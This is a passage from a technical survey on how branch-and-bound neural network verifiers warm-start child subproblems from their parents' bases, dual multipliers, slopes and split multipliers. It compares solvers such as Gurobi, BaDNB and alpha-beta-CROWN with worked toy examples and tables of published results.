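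In their branch-and-bound experiments, the dual solvers start each child from its parent's dual variables. For Gurobi, the improvement they describe is solving different subproblems in parallel on CPUs, and they don't report passing a basis from parent to child. This matters when interpreting their comparison, because the GPU dual solvers finished sooner but were also the only ones with a documented warm start.

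*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the verifier BaBSR. When Gurobi computes all the intermediate bounds, they found it faster to build a new model for every subproblem, which discards any earlier basis. For methods that need less computation for these bounds, such as BaBSR, they create one model and update its constraints at each subproblem. This avoids rebuilding the model but does not restore the parent's basis, and BaBSR's updates to the intermediate bounds also change the model's coefficients. The list of open subproblems stores each subproblem with its bound, and the search takes the lowest bound first, so any reuse of a parent's basis would be incidental.

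A faster restart would have helped on a network with 4,804 activation nodes, where each linear program took more than two seconds, so fewer than 1,800 could be solved within the one-hour limit.

Rebuilding the relaxation at every node was still worthwhile on small networks. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), an earlier version of this work, measured the time per node on 20 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A verifier called reluBaB, which recomputes every intermediate bound at every node, took 1.69 seconds per node. Planet, which also splits ReLUs but builds its relaxation only once, took 0.0015 seconds. Warm starts can explain only part of this gap, because reluBaB solves many additional programs to get the intermediate bounds. reluBaB still clearly outperformed Planet across the full set of properties, because its tighter bounds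 led to far fewer nodes. Freezing the relaxation just to preserve the basis could therefore make a verifier slower overall.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar pattern. Its algorithm compares two runs of a network and splits on the sign of the difference between corresponding neurons. It adds each split to the linear program as a constraint, which suits the dual simplex method. But the queue stores only each subproblem's list of split constraints, and the algorithm recomputes the neurons' bounds for each subproblem.

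### Splits inside a mixed-integer solver

A verifier can instead give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver and let it do the branching. Bunel and colleagues describe the usual encoding, which gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable δ and these constraints:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two constraints gives the triangle's upper line again. A split fixes δ at 0 or 1, so it only tightens the limits on that variable. As long as the solver doesn't change l and u in these constraints, A stays the same and the parent's basis stays dual feasible.

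In the 2017 measurements, Gurobi's mixed-integer solver took 0.017 seconds per node on this encoding, a hundredth of reluBaB's time. Again, the two do different amounts of work at each node, so the ratio does not measure how much reusing the basis helps.

### Reuse between separate verification problems

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, use information from solving one verification problem, the source, to warm-start the solver on another, the target. This is related to warm-starting a child node from its parent, but the information passes between separate problems. Incremental methods built into verifiers also reuse earlier work, but each handles a specific kind of change, such as an update to the network. Bosman and colleagues work inside the solver so that one mechanism can cover several kinds of change.

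SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver, can reuse both its search tree and its pool of cutting planes. Besides the list of splits, the stored tree includes each node's active variables and constraints and the data needed to restart its linear program (Ralphs, 2013, *Solve from Warm Start*). SYMPHONY saves memory by recording only how each child differs from its parent.

The theory extends the argument for dual feasibility. Suppose node i has an optimal basis and the right-hand side changes from b to d. The old basis then gives the lower bound

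l_i(d) = c_B B⁻¹ d + k_i,

where k_i is a constant that accounts for the variables outside the basis. Dual feasibility does not depend on the right-hand side, so this bound on node i is valid for every d. The smallest l_i(d) over the tree's leaves is then a lower bound for the whole new problem, available before the solver does any new work. If A changes, the solver can keep the tree, but the old bounds and cuts may no longer be valid. Battista and Ralphs (2023) accordingly describe SYMPHONY's warm start as a feature for right-hand-side changes.

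Bosman and colleagues ran their experiments on three small fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, using ten images and a limit of one hour per problem. They changed the perturbation radius, the image or the network. They say that a new radius changes only the limits on the input, while a new image or network also changes the coefficients. The table gives their counts summed across networks and the mean times for each network.

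| Change from source to target | Pairs | Faster | Slower | Mean seconds without and with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger radius, both robust | 1,780 | 1,444 | 23 | 538 → 16; 730 → 83; 503 → 21 |
| Smaller radius, both with a counterexample | 120 | 4 | 116 | 142 → 731 |
| Nearest solved radius to one that had timed out | 191 | 191 | 0 | 3,600 → 877; 3,600 → 512; 3,600 → 341 |
| Different image | 231 | 150 | 30 | 1,333 → 218; 1,635 → 295; 1,804 → 65 |
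| Different network | 133 | 54 | 43 | 978 → 350 |

The counts leave out 69 pairs on which the warm start led to an error. The totals are also uncertain because Bosman and colleagues report them inconsistently. Their conclusion gives 300 newly solved problems out of 474 that had timed out, and 301 slowdowns in 1,128 cases, but their detailed results add up to 255 newly solved pairs and 212 slowdowns in 2,455.

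Bosman and colleagues say that their baseline should not be considered state of the art. They chose SYMPHONY because its warm start can be inspected, and they left out the bound propagation that modern verifiers rely on. A faster verifier would leave less time for warm-starting to save.

A child node probably cannot achieve the largest gains in the table, because SYMPHONY restored an entire search tree and a newly created child has none. The experiments do not measure the tree's contribution separately from that of the cuts or node bases, but the results for new images suggest that the tree matters a great deal. The coefficients changed with each new image, so the stored bounds and cuts might no longer have been valid, yet mean times still fell by 82% to 96%. A plausible explanation is that the splits that worked for one image also worked for another.

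The radius experiments come closer to a split, because both change limits and leave the coefficients alone. But the robust pairs enlarge the set of allowed inputs, whereas a split shrinks it. According to the experimental setup, the pairs with counterexamples always shrink the set, although Bosman and colleagues' discussion describes the source radius as the smaller one. Everything learned from the source remains valid when the set shrinks, but these runs still took five times as long on average. A valid lower bound helps to rule out counterexamples, but on these targets the solver had to find one, and SYMPHONY has no adversarial attack to help.

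## How do Lagrangian-decomposition verifiers reuse the parent's dual variables?

A Lagrangian-decomposition verifier passes one number per ReLU from parent to child, the decomposition multiplier ρ. Each node stores its own values, so the search can visit nodes in any order, and a GPU can bound hundreds of unrelated nodes at once. De Palma and colleagues initialized every dual solver they tested inside a search tree from the parent's dual variables. They never ran the search without this warm start, so their results show that warm-started solvers work well but not how much the warm start contributes.

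### How the decomposition works

The triangle relaxation is slow to minimize as a whole because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Lagrangian decomposition breaks this link by giving every ReLU's input two copies. The copy z_A is the value that the preceding linear layer produces, and z_B is the value that the ReLU's triangle uses. Requiring z_A = z_B for every ReLU leaves the problem unchanged. The verifier then drops that requirement and charges for disagreement instead:

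q(ρ) = min of f + Σ ρ(z_B − z_A)

The sum runs over all ReLUs. For a fixed ρ, the problem falls apart into blocks that share no variables, and each block has an exact solution:

- **Input box and first linear layer.** The objective is linear in x, so the minimum is at a corner of the box.
- **Unstable ReLU.** The objective is ρz + ay, where a is the coefficient that the later layers put on the ReLU's output. Its values at the triangle's corners are ρl at (l, 0), 0 at (0, 0) and (ρ + a)u at (u, u), and the verifier takes the smallest.
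- **Stable or split ReLU.** Here y is either z or 0, so the objective is linear in z and the minimum is at one end of the interval. A split cuts that interval at 0.

Multiplying by the weights is the same operation as a forward pass, and multiplying ρ by them is the same as backpropagating a gradient, so standard deep-learning software can do both.

To improve the bound, the verifier moves each ρ in proportion to the disagreement it finds:

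new ρ = ρ + s(z_B − z_A)

Here s is the step size, and z_B − z_A is a supergradient of q, the counterpart of a gradient for a concave function with kinks.

In the toy network, the default slope of 1 corresponds to ρ = −1 for the first ReLU and ρ = 0.25 for the second. The blocks are then:

| Block | Objective | Minimum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.75x + 0.125 | −0.625 | x = −1, so z_A is −1 and −1.5 |
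| First ReLU | y − z | 0 | z_B = 0 |
| Second ReLU | 0.25z − y | −0.375 | z_B = −1.5 |

Together with the constant 0.1, these add up to −0.90, the bound that the default rule gave at the root. Each ReLU has another corner with the same minimum, and the solver may pick either. With the choices in the table, the two copies of the first ReLU's input differ by 1, and the two copies of the second ReLU's input agree. A step of size 0.1 therefore raises the first ρ to −0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, and the bound rises to −0.80.

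### The solvers

The supergradient solver repeats this step, using Adam to scale the updates. It can overshoot a kink and lower the bound. De Palma and colleagues' pseudocode returns the bound at the last ρ rather than the best bound found, so a verifier has to record its starting bound separately to keep it.

Their proximal solver adds a second penalty, (z_B − z_A)²/(2η), for each ReLU. This penalty couples the blocks again, so the minimization no longer has a closed form, and the solver approximates it with the Frank-Wolfe method. For each layer in turn, it finds the corner that minimizes a linear approximation of the objective and moves the current copies toward that corner, using a formula for the best fraction between 0 and 1. After two passes over the layers, the solver adds (z_B − z_A)/η to ρ, so a larger η makes the changes to ρ smaller.

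If the solver did each minimization exactly, its new ρ would maximize q minus a penalty for moving away from the previous ρ, so the bound could never fall. Two passes only approximate the minimum, so this guarantee does not strictly apply.

De Palma and colleagues also tested DSG+, their name for an older method from Dvijotham and colleagues (2018). DSG+ has two multipliers per ReLU, one for the linear equation that produces z and one for y = ReLU(z). De Palma and colleagues prove that using the first set of multipliers as ρ gives a decomposition bound at least as high as the one DSG+ gets from both sets.

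The solvers take different amounts of time per iteration. To give them roughly equal time at each node, De Palma and colleagues allowed 100 iterations for the proximal solver, 160 for the supergradient solver and 260 for DSG+.

### Starting from CROWN or from the parent

The root has no parent, so the verifier makes a cold start there. It runs one backward pass with CROWN's default slopes and sets each ρ to minus the coefficient on that ReLU's input z, which reproduces CROWN's bound. An earlier version of the same work, *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020), took its default start from a looser one-pass method by Wong and Kolter, in which each ReLU's lower bounding line is parallel to its upper one.

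Below the root, each child starts from the ρ with which its parent finished. As shown earlier, this ρ cannot give the child a lower bound than the parent's. A CROWN start has no such guarantee, but it can still do better. Suppose the verifier splits the toy network's second ReLU, leaves the first one's intermediate bounds alone, and the parent has reached its best ρ, which is −0.25 and 0.25:

| Child | Starting bound from parent's ρ | Starting bound from CROWN | Best bound |
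|---|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU inactive | −0.15 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Second ReLU active | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the active child, the default slope of 1 happens to be right. The two ReLUs contribute x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5 everywhere, so the CROWN start proves the property without any iterations. In the inactive child, the same default gives a bound 0.75 looser than the parent's ρ does.

A verifier could compute both starting bounds and begin from the higher one. BaDNB's branching rule already computes CROWN bounds for both children of every candidate split, so BaDNB could reuse them for this comparison. De Palma and colleagues do not describe doing so.

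### The smaller step size

De Palma and colleagues used a smaller initial step size when starting from the parent's dual variables. In their tests without branching, where every run began from CROWN, the step size for the supergradient solver and DSG+ fell linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001. Inside the search tree, it fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, and they say they chose the smaller initial value to account for the parent initialization.

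The toy network's active child shows why a large first step can worsen the bound. At the inherited ρ, the input block's objective is constant, so every x in the box is a minimizer. If the solver returns x = 1, the copies of the first ReLU's input are z_A = 1 and z_B = 0. A step of size s then lowers the first ρ by s, and the bound falls from −0.15 to −0.15 − s. An initial step size of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes this drop ten times smaller.

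Small steps also keep the solver close to where it started. Adam typically moves each multiplier by no more than about the step size per iteration, so 160 iterations can move a multiplier by roughly 0.09 on the smaller schedule, compared with 0.81 on the larger one. In the toy network's active child, both multipliers must move by 0.75 to reach the best bound, and by more than 0.15 to prove the property. On the smaller schedule, both children's bounds would stop at about −0.06, and the verifier would have to split again.

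The next generation would continue from there, so a node at depth 10 starts from a ρ that ten earlier runs have already adjusted, each on a slightly different problem. Multipliers in a real network may have a very different scale from the toy network's, so these distances only illustrate the tradeoff. They do show that a fair comparison of warm and cold starts would have to tune the step size separately for each.

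### What a child inherits and what it resets

| Quantity | At the child |
|---|---|
| ρ | Copied from the parent |
| Step size | Starts again at the top of its schedule |
| Adam's running averages of past gradients | Neither version describes passing them on |
| Proximal solver's copies z_A and z_B | Recomputed from the inherited ρ |
| Proximal solver's momentum | Not used inside the tree |
| Proximal weight η | Constant at 100 |

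The proximal solver recomputes its copies because Frank-Wolfe needs a starting point that satisfies the constraints, and the split may have removed the corner where the parent's copies lay. Minimizing each block at the inherited ρ takes only one evaluation of q and gives copies that satisfy the child's constraints.

In the tests without branching, De Palma and colleagues used momentum, adding 0.3 of the previous update to the next one, and increased η from 10 to 500 over each run. Inside the branch-and-bound tree, they used no momentum and kept η fixed, so the proximal solver has no schedule to restart.

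Storing ρ takes little memory. At four bytes per value, it takes about 13 kilobytes per node for the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs, and about 27 kilobytes for the Deep network, which has 6,756. DSG+ needs twice as much because it has twice as many multipliers.

### Results inside a search tree

De Palma and colleagues compared these solvers inside the same verifier, BaBSR, on 100 robustness properties for each of three image classifiers, with a one-hour limit per property. The one-pass entry uses the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method at each node, and Gurobi solves the triangle relaxation to optimality on six CPU cores. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of subproblems and the share of properties that timed out.

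| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG+ | 813 s; 135,686; 20% | 639 s; 73,592; 13% | 257 s; 21,929; 4% |
| Supergradient | 776 s; 147,347; 19% | 562 s; 74,274; 12% | 229 s; 14,851; 3% |
| Proximal | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |
| One-pass | 2,418 s; 725,628; 66% | 3,043 s; 736,415; 84% | 2,055 s; 382,353; 53% |
| Gurobi | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |

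The dual solvers were the fastest on all three networks, and the differences in speed among them were small compared with their lead over the one-pass bounds.

Bunel and colleagues had compared the same three dual solvers on larger sets of properties, with the same iteration budgets, step sizes and initialization from the parent. On all three networks, the proximal solver had the lowest mean time, the supergradient solver was slightly slower, and DSG+ was the slowest. On the Wide network, 18% of 300 properties timed out with the proximal solver and 20% with DSG+.

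### Does inheritance explain the gap?

One-pass bounds did much worse inside the tree than De Palma and colleagues' tests without branching would suggest. They explain this by saying that one-pass methods cannot pass dual information from parent to child, while dual solvers can exploit the small change that a split makes. But the one-pass method differs from the dual solvers in two ways: it ignores the parent, and it does not optimize anything. Separating the two would take four configurations, and the experiments cover only two of them:

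| Start | No iterations | With iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule at every node | 53% to 84% timed out | Not tested |
| Parent's ρ | Not tested | 3% to 20% timed out |

The cold-start configuration is missing from the main text and appendices of both versions. Bunel and colleagues also left one-pass bounds out of their branch-and-bound experiments, so the earlier version cannot help separate the effects.

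We can fill in the bottom-left cell from theory when the intermediate bounds stay fixed. As shown earlier, at least one child then starts at its parent's bound, so some path from the root to a leaf keeps the root's bound all the way down. A verifier that inherited ρ and never adjusted it could therefore prove only what it had already proved at the root. Inheritance alone doesn't tighten the bounds on this path, though BaBSR's updates to the intermediate bounds could tighten them at some nodes.

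Gurobi is a useful substitute for the top-right cell because it solves each relaxation to optimality, so its bound does not depend on where it starts. It timed out on 25%, 17% and 7% of properties, compared with 66%, 84% and 53% for the one-pass bounds, even though it processed about a hundredth as many subproblems on the Base network. Tighter bounds are therefore enough to produce most of the difference in timeouts without reusing the parent's solution.

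The gap may also have widened inside the tree because a looser bound needs more splits before it rises above 0. Each extra level of splitting can double the number of nodes, so a moderately looser bound can make the verifier much slower.

The one-pass method gained surprisingly little speed in return. Dividing mean time by mean subproblems gives 3.3 milliseconds per node on the Base network, compared with 4.9 for the proximal solver, which runs 100 iterations. On the Deep network, the figures are 5.4 and 11.4. Much of each node's time apparently went to work that both verifiers share, such as updating intermediate bounds. If so, a warm start that eliminated every iteration would have cut the proximal solver's time per node by only about a third on Base and a half on Deep. These figures are rough because the methods searched different trees.

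Starting from the parent's dual variables may still help. The dual solvers stop well before they converge, which is when the starting point matters most. A cold start with the same compute budget might have given considerably worse bounds, but the experiments do not measure the difference.

### BaDNB and its changing iteration budget

BaDNB keeps the proximal solver and still initializes each child's dual variables from its parent's, but it changes the rest of BaBSR. De Palma and colleagues added the changes one at a time, and the table gives the mean time per property in seconds.

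| Configuration | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 | 499 | 207 |
| New branching rule | 527 | 246 | 31 |
| CROWN added to the intermediate bounds | 385 | 248 | 18 |
| Intermediate bounds computed only at the root | 329 | 230 | 11 |
| Changing iteration budget (BaDNB) | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |

When intermediate bounds are computed only at the root, a child differs from its parent in just one ReLU's relaxation, so the parent's dual variables should be a good starting point. Computing them only at the root loosened the bounds and increased the Base search tree from about 57,000 subproblems to 97,000, but each subproblem took so much less time that the total time still fell.

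The changing budget rests on a comparison between splitting and iterating. BaDNB starts with a small number of iterations, T₀, and has a list of larger budgets to move to. It keeps a moving average, i, of how much the bound improves from parent to child, and each child inherits and updates this average. It also measures, on a test subproblem at depth 4, how much the next larger budget would raise the bound. The verifier moves to the larger budget when

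i < (gain from the larger budget) × (time with the current budget)/(time with the larger budget)

where i belongs to the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch. Deep in the tree, splits tend to bring smaller improvements, so extra iterations become the better use of time.

A warm start affects this calculation. When a child continues from its parent's unfinished ρ, its bound improves partly from the split and partly from the extra optimization. The average i includes both, so splitting can look more effective than it would from a cold start, and BaDNB may keep a small budget for longer. That may be sensible, since the children continue the unfinished optimization anyway.

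### Inheriting an active set

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU as a function of its own input z. Anderson and colleagues (2020) obtained a tighter relaxation by considering the ReLU together with the linear layer that produces z. It adds upper limits on the ReLU's output y, one for almost every subset of the ReLU's incoming connections. A ReLU with 100 inputs has 2^100 such subsets, so no solver can keep a multiplier for each limit.

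*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* solves this problem with an active set, a small collection of the extra constraints whose multipliers may be non-zero. The set starts empty, which leaves a dual of the ordinary triangle relaxation that the paper calls Big-M. After some iterations, the solver finds the extra constraint that the current minimizer violates most and adds it to the set. Finding it takes time proportional to the number of connections, because the solver can decide separately for each connection whether to include it. The new multipliers start at 0, so the bound does not change until the next step.

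In a search tree, a child's dual variables start from its parent's values. A multiplier for an extra constraint is meaningful only with the subset that defines that constraint, so a child that inherits these multipliers must also inherit the active set. The stated rule does not specify whether the child inherits the subsets, and this choice affects its starting bound.

If the child keeps the subsets, its bound cannot start below the parent's. The argument differs slightly from the one for ρ because l and u are coefficients here in the constraints that the solver has moved into the objective. Tightening l or u lowers the upper limits on y. Since the multipliers are non-negative, the penalized objective cannot fall at any point, and no new points become allowed.

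If the child drops the subsets, it effectively sets their multipliers to 0. The parent's optimizer adjusted the remaining multipliers together with the dropped ones, so the child's starting bound can be lower than the parent's. The solver also has to find the violated constraints again.

But keeping the subsets takes more memory. Adding one subset for every ReLU in the Base network requires storing about 332,000 yes-or-no choices, or 41 kilobytes at one bit each, plus 13 kilobytes of multipliers. The total is about four times the size of ρ. If every generation added subsets without removing any, the active set and the time per iteration would also grow with depth.

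### When a child moves to the tighter solver

Many nodes do not need the tighter relaxation, so the verifier begins with Big-M and switches where it expects the extra computation to pay off. At the root, it runs both solvers and records the gain g, the amount by which the tighter bound exceeds the looser one. For a node s whose parent has a Big-M bound of −b, it estimates how many nodes each solver would need below s:

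- Big-M: 2^(b/i + 1) − 1
- Active set: 2^((b − g)/i + 1) − 1

As before, i is the average improvement per split, so b/i estimates how many more levels of splitting the search needs. If the ratio of the two sizes exceeds the ratio of the solvers' running times, the verifier uses the tighter solver for s and its descendants.

Suppose b = 1, i = 0.1 and g = 0.3. Big-M would need 10 more levels and 2,047 nodes, while the active-set solver would need 7 levels and 255 nodes. The tree would be about one-eighth the size, so the verifier would switch if the tighter solver took less than eight times as long per node. For large trees the ratio is close to 2^(g/i), so a switch becomes more likely as each split brings less improvement.

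A child that uses the active-set solver can still warm-start from a parent that used Big-M. Big-M is the active-set solver with an empty active set, so the child can start from the parent's Big-M multipliers and then add constraints.

With 100 iterations per node, the active-set solver reduced the mean time on the Base network from 827 seconds with Big-M to 422, and timeouts from 19% to 7%. Switching between the two solvers reduced the mean time slightly further, to 415 seconds. Switching helped more on the Deep network, where the mean time fell from 227 seconds with the active-set solver alone to 200. Increasing the iterations to 600 reduced the Base time to 360 seconds, but 1,650 iterations raised it to 463.

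All of these dual solvers used the parent start, so the comparison measures the value of a tighter relaxation, not of inheritance. The settings differ from BaDNB's in the initial step size. The paper reports reusing the settings from its tests without branching, except for the number of iterations, which implies that Big-M's step size still began at 0.01. Big-M has different multipliers, so the same number need not mean an equally large step, but its results suggest that a parent start does not always require a smaller one.

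## How do alpha-beta-CROWN style verifiers reuse slopes and split multipliers?

A verifier like alpha-beta-CROWN can pass a child its parent's slope for every ReLU that is still unstable and its parent's multiplier for every earlier split on the branch. The child no longer needs a slope for the newly split ReLU, but it needs a new multiplier for that split's constraint. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that alpha-beta-CROWN won the international verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

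The published algorithm does not specify what a child subproblem inherits from its parent. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, the bounding routine receives only the network and a list of subproblems. It returns a lower and an upper bound for each, which the verifier stores with the subproblem's constraints. The pseudocode does not show slopes or multipliers passing between calls, so it is compatible with either a cold or a warm start. The best documentary evidence that current versions use a warm start is their default learning rates, which would work poorly with a cold start.

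### One node, from the root to its children

The steps below combine the pseudocode with the documented options and add the values that a warm start has to carry.

1. **Optimize the root.** alpha-beta-CROWN computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. As auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes, the slopes start from a single CROWN pass, and Adam then adjusts them. By default the library keeps the values from the best iteration instead of the last, but to save time it starts looking for the best one only halfway through the run.
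2. **Store the node.** If the bound is not above 0, the verifier puts the node on a list. A warm start requires it to store the slopes and split multipliers there too. The pseudocode also stores an upper bound, which is the value of f at the input where the linear lower bound is smallest. If that value is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. **Choose a ReLU.** The verifier takes a batch of nodes from the list and picks one unstable ReLU in each. Wang and colleagues used two rules for this: BaBSR, which scores every ReLU with a quick estimate, and FSB, which computes actual bounds for the few best candidates.
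4. **Create two children.** Each child copies the parent's slopes and multipliers. The intermediate bounds stay as they were at the root, except that the split ReLU's lower limit rises to 0 in the active child and its upper limit falls to 0 in the inactive one.
5. **Set the new multiplier.** auto_LiRPA has an option for initializing slopes but lists none for split multipliers, which suggests that they start at 0 instead of at the matching values derived earlier.
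6. **Optimize the batch.** Adam adjusts all the children's slopes and multipliers together. Nodes at different depths have different numbers of multipliers, which the verifier can even out by adding unused ones fixed at 0.
7. **Discard or store.** The verifier drops every child whose bound is above 0 and returns the rest to the list with their new values.

Wang and colleagues also end the search if the list reaches a maximum length, which they describe as a memory limit. If each node stores more values, fewer nodes fit in the same amount of memory.

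### What an inherited split multiplier can do

Fast-and-Complete, the 2020 verifier by Xu and colleagues, came before split multipliers. It optimized slopes and treated a split ReLU as linear, but it could not otherwise use the constraint on the sign of the ReLU's input when propagating bounds. This is equivalent to fixing every β at 0.

In the toy network, suppose the verifier has fixed the first ReLU as active and the second as inactive, so x lies between 0 and 0.5. On that interval f(x) = x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Without multipliers, the verifier minimizes x + 0.1 over the whole box [−1, 1] and gets −0.90. It has no slope left to adjust and no ReLU left to split. Fast-and-Complete needed a linear-programming solver to settle such cases.

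With a multiplier β on the first ReLU's split, the linear bound becomes (1 − β)x + 0.1, and a β between 0.9 and 1.1 proves the property. Whether the optimizer reaches that range depends on β's starting value. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate for β started at 0.05, so β can change by about 0.83 over the 20 iterations of one run. If β starts at 0, it stops short of 0.9 and the bound ends at about −0.07.

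Now suppose the verifier reaches the same node in two stages and each child inherits its parent's multipliers. It splits the first ReLU, and in the active child the optimizer raises β from 0 to about 0.75, where the bound is −0.15. When it then splits the second ReLU, the inactive grandchild inherits β = 0.75, so the optimizer continues from where it stopped in the parent. The bound starts at −0.15 and rises above 0 on the fourth iteration, which finishes the proof.

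With a cold start, the verifier could still prove this node, but it would need more computation. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' completeness argument, in which the bound is a concave function of the multipliers once every ReLU is split. They suggest using a line search, which chooses each step's length by testing the bound, so that convergence does not depend on a preset learning rate.

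### Settings in 2021 and now

The current defaults in the table come from MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents MATLAB's 2026 interface to alpha-beta-CROWN. The last two rows are calculated from the others, again assuming that Adam moves a parameter by at most the learning rate in each step.

| Setting | Wang and colleagues, 2021 | MATLAB interface, root | MATLAB interface, branch and bound |
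|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Learning rate for slopes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate for split multipliers | 0.05 | No splits yet | 0.05 |
| Decay factor per iteration | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Farthest a slope can move | 1.66 | 4.34 | 0.32 |
| Farthest a split multiplier can move | 0.83 | No splits yet | 1.59 |

A slope lies between 0 and 1. With the 2021 settings, it could cross that whole range at a single node, so those settings could work with a cold start. With the current defaults, it can cross only about a third of the range during branch and bound, so a child's slope that started at the default value of 1 could not get below 0.68.

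Splitting only the second ReLU in the same toy network gives an inactive child and an active child. Proving the property for the inactive child requires a slope below 0.1 on the first ReLU. Starting from the inherited slope of 0.25, the optimizer proves it in 18 iterations. With a cold start from 1, the bound is still about −0.58 after all 50. The cold start is still better for the active child, where it requires no iterations and the inherited slope again requires 18.

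A learning rate this small makes sense if most slopes start close to good values, as they would with a warm start. The rate for split multipliers has stayed at 0.05, which also fits, because every child has at least one new multiplier that may start far from a good value. This evidence is indirect, but the tenfold difference between the slope rates at the root and below it would be hard to explain with a cold start.

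The root's larger budget also makes sense because the root run happens only once and, under a warm start, every later node builds on its slopes. Doubling the iterations at the children would add work at every node. Children can also stop early, since both the interface and the library stop by default after ten iterations without improvement. A child that starts near its best bound may therefore use far fewer than 50 iterations.

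However, the defaults are only a fallback. The project page for *β-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) states that the paper's code is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN and gives a separate configuration file for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks.

In some configurations, a child has no optimized slopes or split multipliers to inherit. A MathWorks example reproduces the developers' settings for ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The settings specify ten optimization iterations for the root and ten for branch and bound, but they also select plain CROWN as the bounding method and split the input box instead of the ReLUs. The verifier therefore normally computes each child's bound in one pass, without optimizing any slopes. The networks have only five inputs, so halving the box quickly makes the subproblems easier.

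### Restarting Adam at each child

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale the next step. Neither Wang and colleagues nor auto_LiRPA's list of options describes storing these averages with a node. Storing them would triple the memory for each parameter, and a new split multiplier has no past gradients to average.

Resetting Adam's averages makes the first step unusually disruptive. With no history, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by almost the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny. At a rate of 0.1, hundreds of nearly optimal slopes in a child would all shift by a tenth of their range at once. A rate of 0.01 makes these shifts ten times smaller, which is another reason to use a lower rate after a warm start.

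Wang and colleagues' algorithm splits many nodes in parallel but only one ReLU in each, so every child gets one new multiplier. A verifier could instead split k ReLUs of the same node before optimizing, for example to fill the GPU early in the search when few nodes exist. This creates 2^k children with k new multipliers each. If these multipliers all start at 0, the losses from the individual splits can add up.

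The matching values still work in this case if the coefficients on all the newly split ReLUs are non-negative. Each value reproduces the parent's coefficient on that ReLU's input, so the backward pass reaches the earlier layers with the same coefficients as in the parent. If any coefficient on a newly split ReLU is negative, the backward pass changes from that layer on, and the verifier has to compute the matching values for earlier layers from the new coefficients.

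### Results on Base, Wide and Deep

Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on the benchmark described earlier. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of branches and the share of properties that timed out.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN with FSB | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |
| Beta-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
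| BaDNB | 309 s; 38,239; 7% | 166 s; 11,214; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |
| Proximal decomposition with BaBSR | 808 s; 195,480; 20% | 506 s; 74,203; 10% | 266 s; 12,723; 4% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |

Beta-CROWN was the fastest on all three networks with either branching rule. The figures for the other verifiers come from their own developers, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap.

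The second and fourth rows are the best pair for comparing bounding methods because they use the same branching rule. On Base, Beta-CROWN took about 0.44 milliseconds per branch and the decomposition verifier took about 4.1, a little over nine times as long. Beta-CROWN ran 20 iterations per node and the proximal solver ran 100, which could explain a factor of five. The remaining factor of almost two could come from faster iterations, a faster GPU or other work at each node.

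The decomposition solver also starts each child from its parent's dual variables, so inheritance does not explain the smaller number of iterations. The two methods differ in how quickly a change spreads through the network. In backward propagation, a change to a slope in the last layer affects the coefficients of every earlier layer in the same pass. A decomposition solver adjusts ρ using the disagreement between neighboring blocks, so a change near the output may need several iterations to affect the layers near the input.

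The 20 iterations also do not have to reach the best bound, since a fast verifier can make up for looser bounds by splitting more often. Beta-CROWN visited more than twice as many branches as the decomposition verifier on Base. But it also worked faster, so it would have visited more branches on any property that ran for the full hour. The averages do not show whether the extra branches came from looser bounds or greater speed. Wang and colleagues did not report a direct test of inheritance, which would run Beta-CROWN twice with only the starting values changed.

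The comparison with Fast-and-Complete has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues say that their split multipliers reduce the number of branches, but Beta-CROWN with either branching rule visited more branches than Fast-and-Complete on Base and Wide. This is probably because Beta-CROWN is faster. At its average rate on Base, Fast-and-Complete could visit about 620,000 branches in an hour, while Beta-CROWN with BaBSR could visit about 8 million, so a few hard properties can greatly raise Beta-CROWN's average. Deep is a fairer test because almost no properties timed out. On Deep, Beta-CROWN with BaBSR needed 205 branches, compared with 2,455 for Fast-and-Complete.

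We can learn little about warm starts from Deep, however. With FSB, the mean was 41 branches in 5.7 seconds, or about 140 milliseconds per branch, compared with 0.57 milliseconds on Base. Most of the time on Deep probably went to the root and other fixed work, which inheritance cannot reduce.

### How much memory the stored values take

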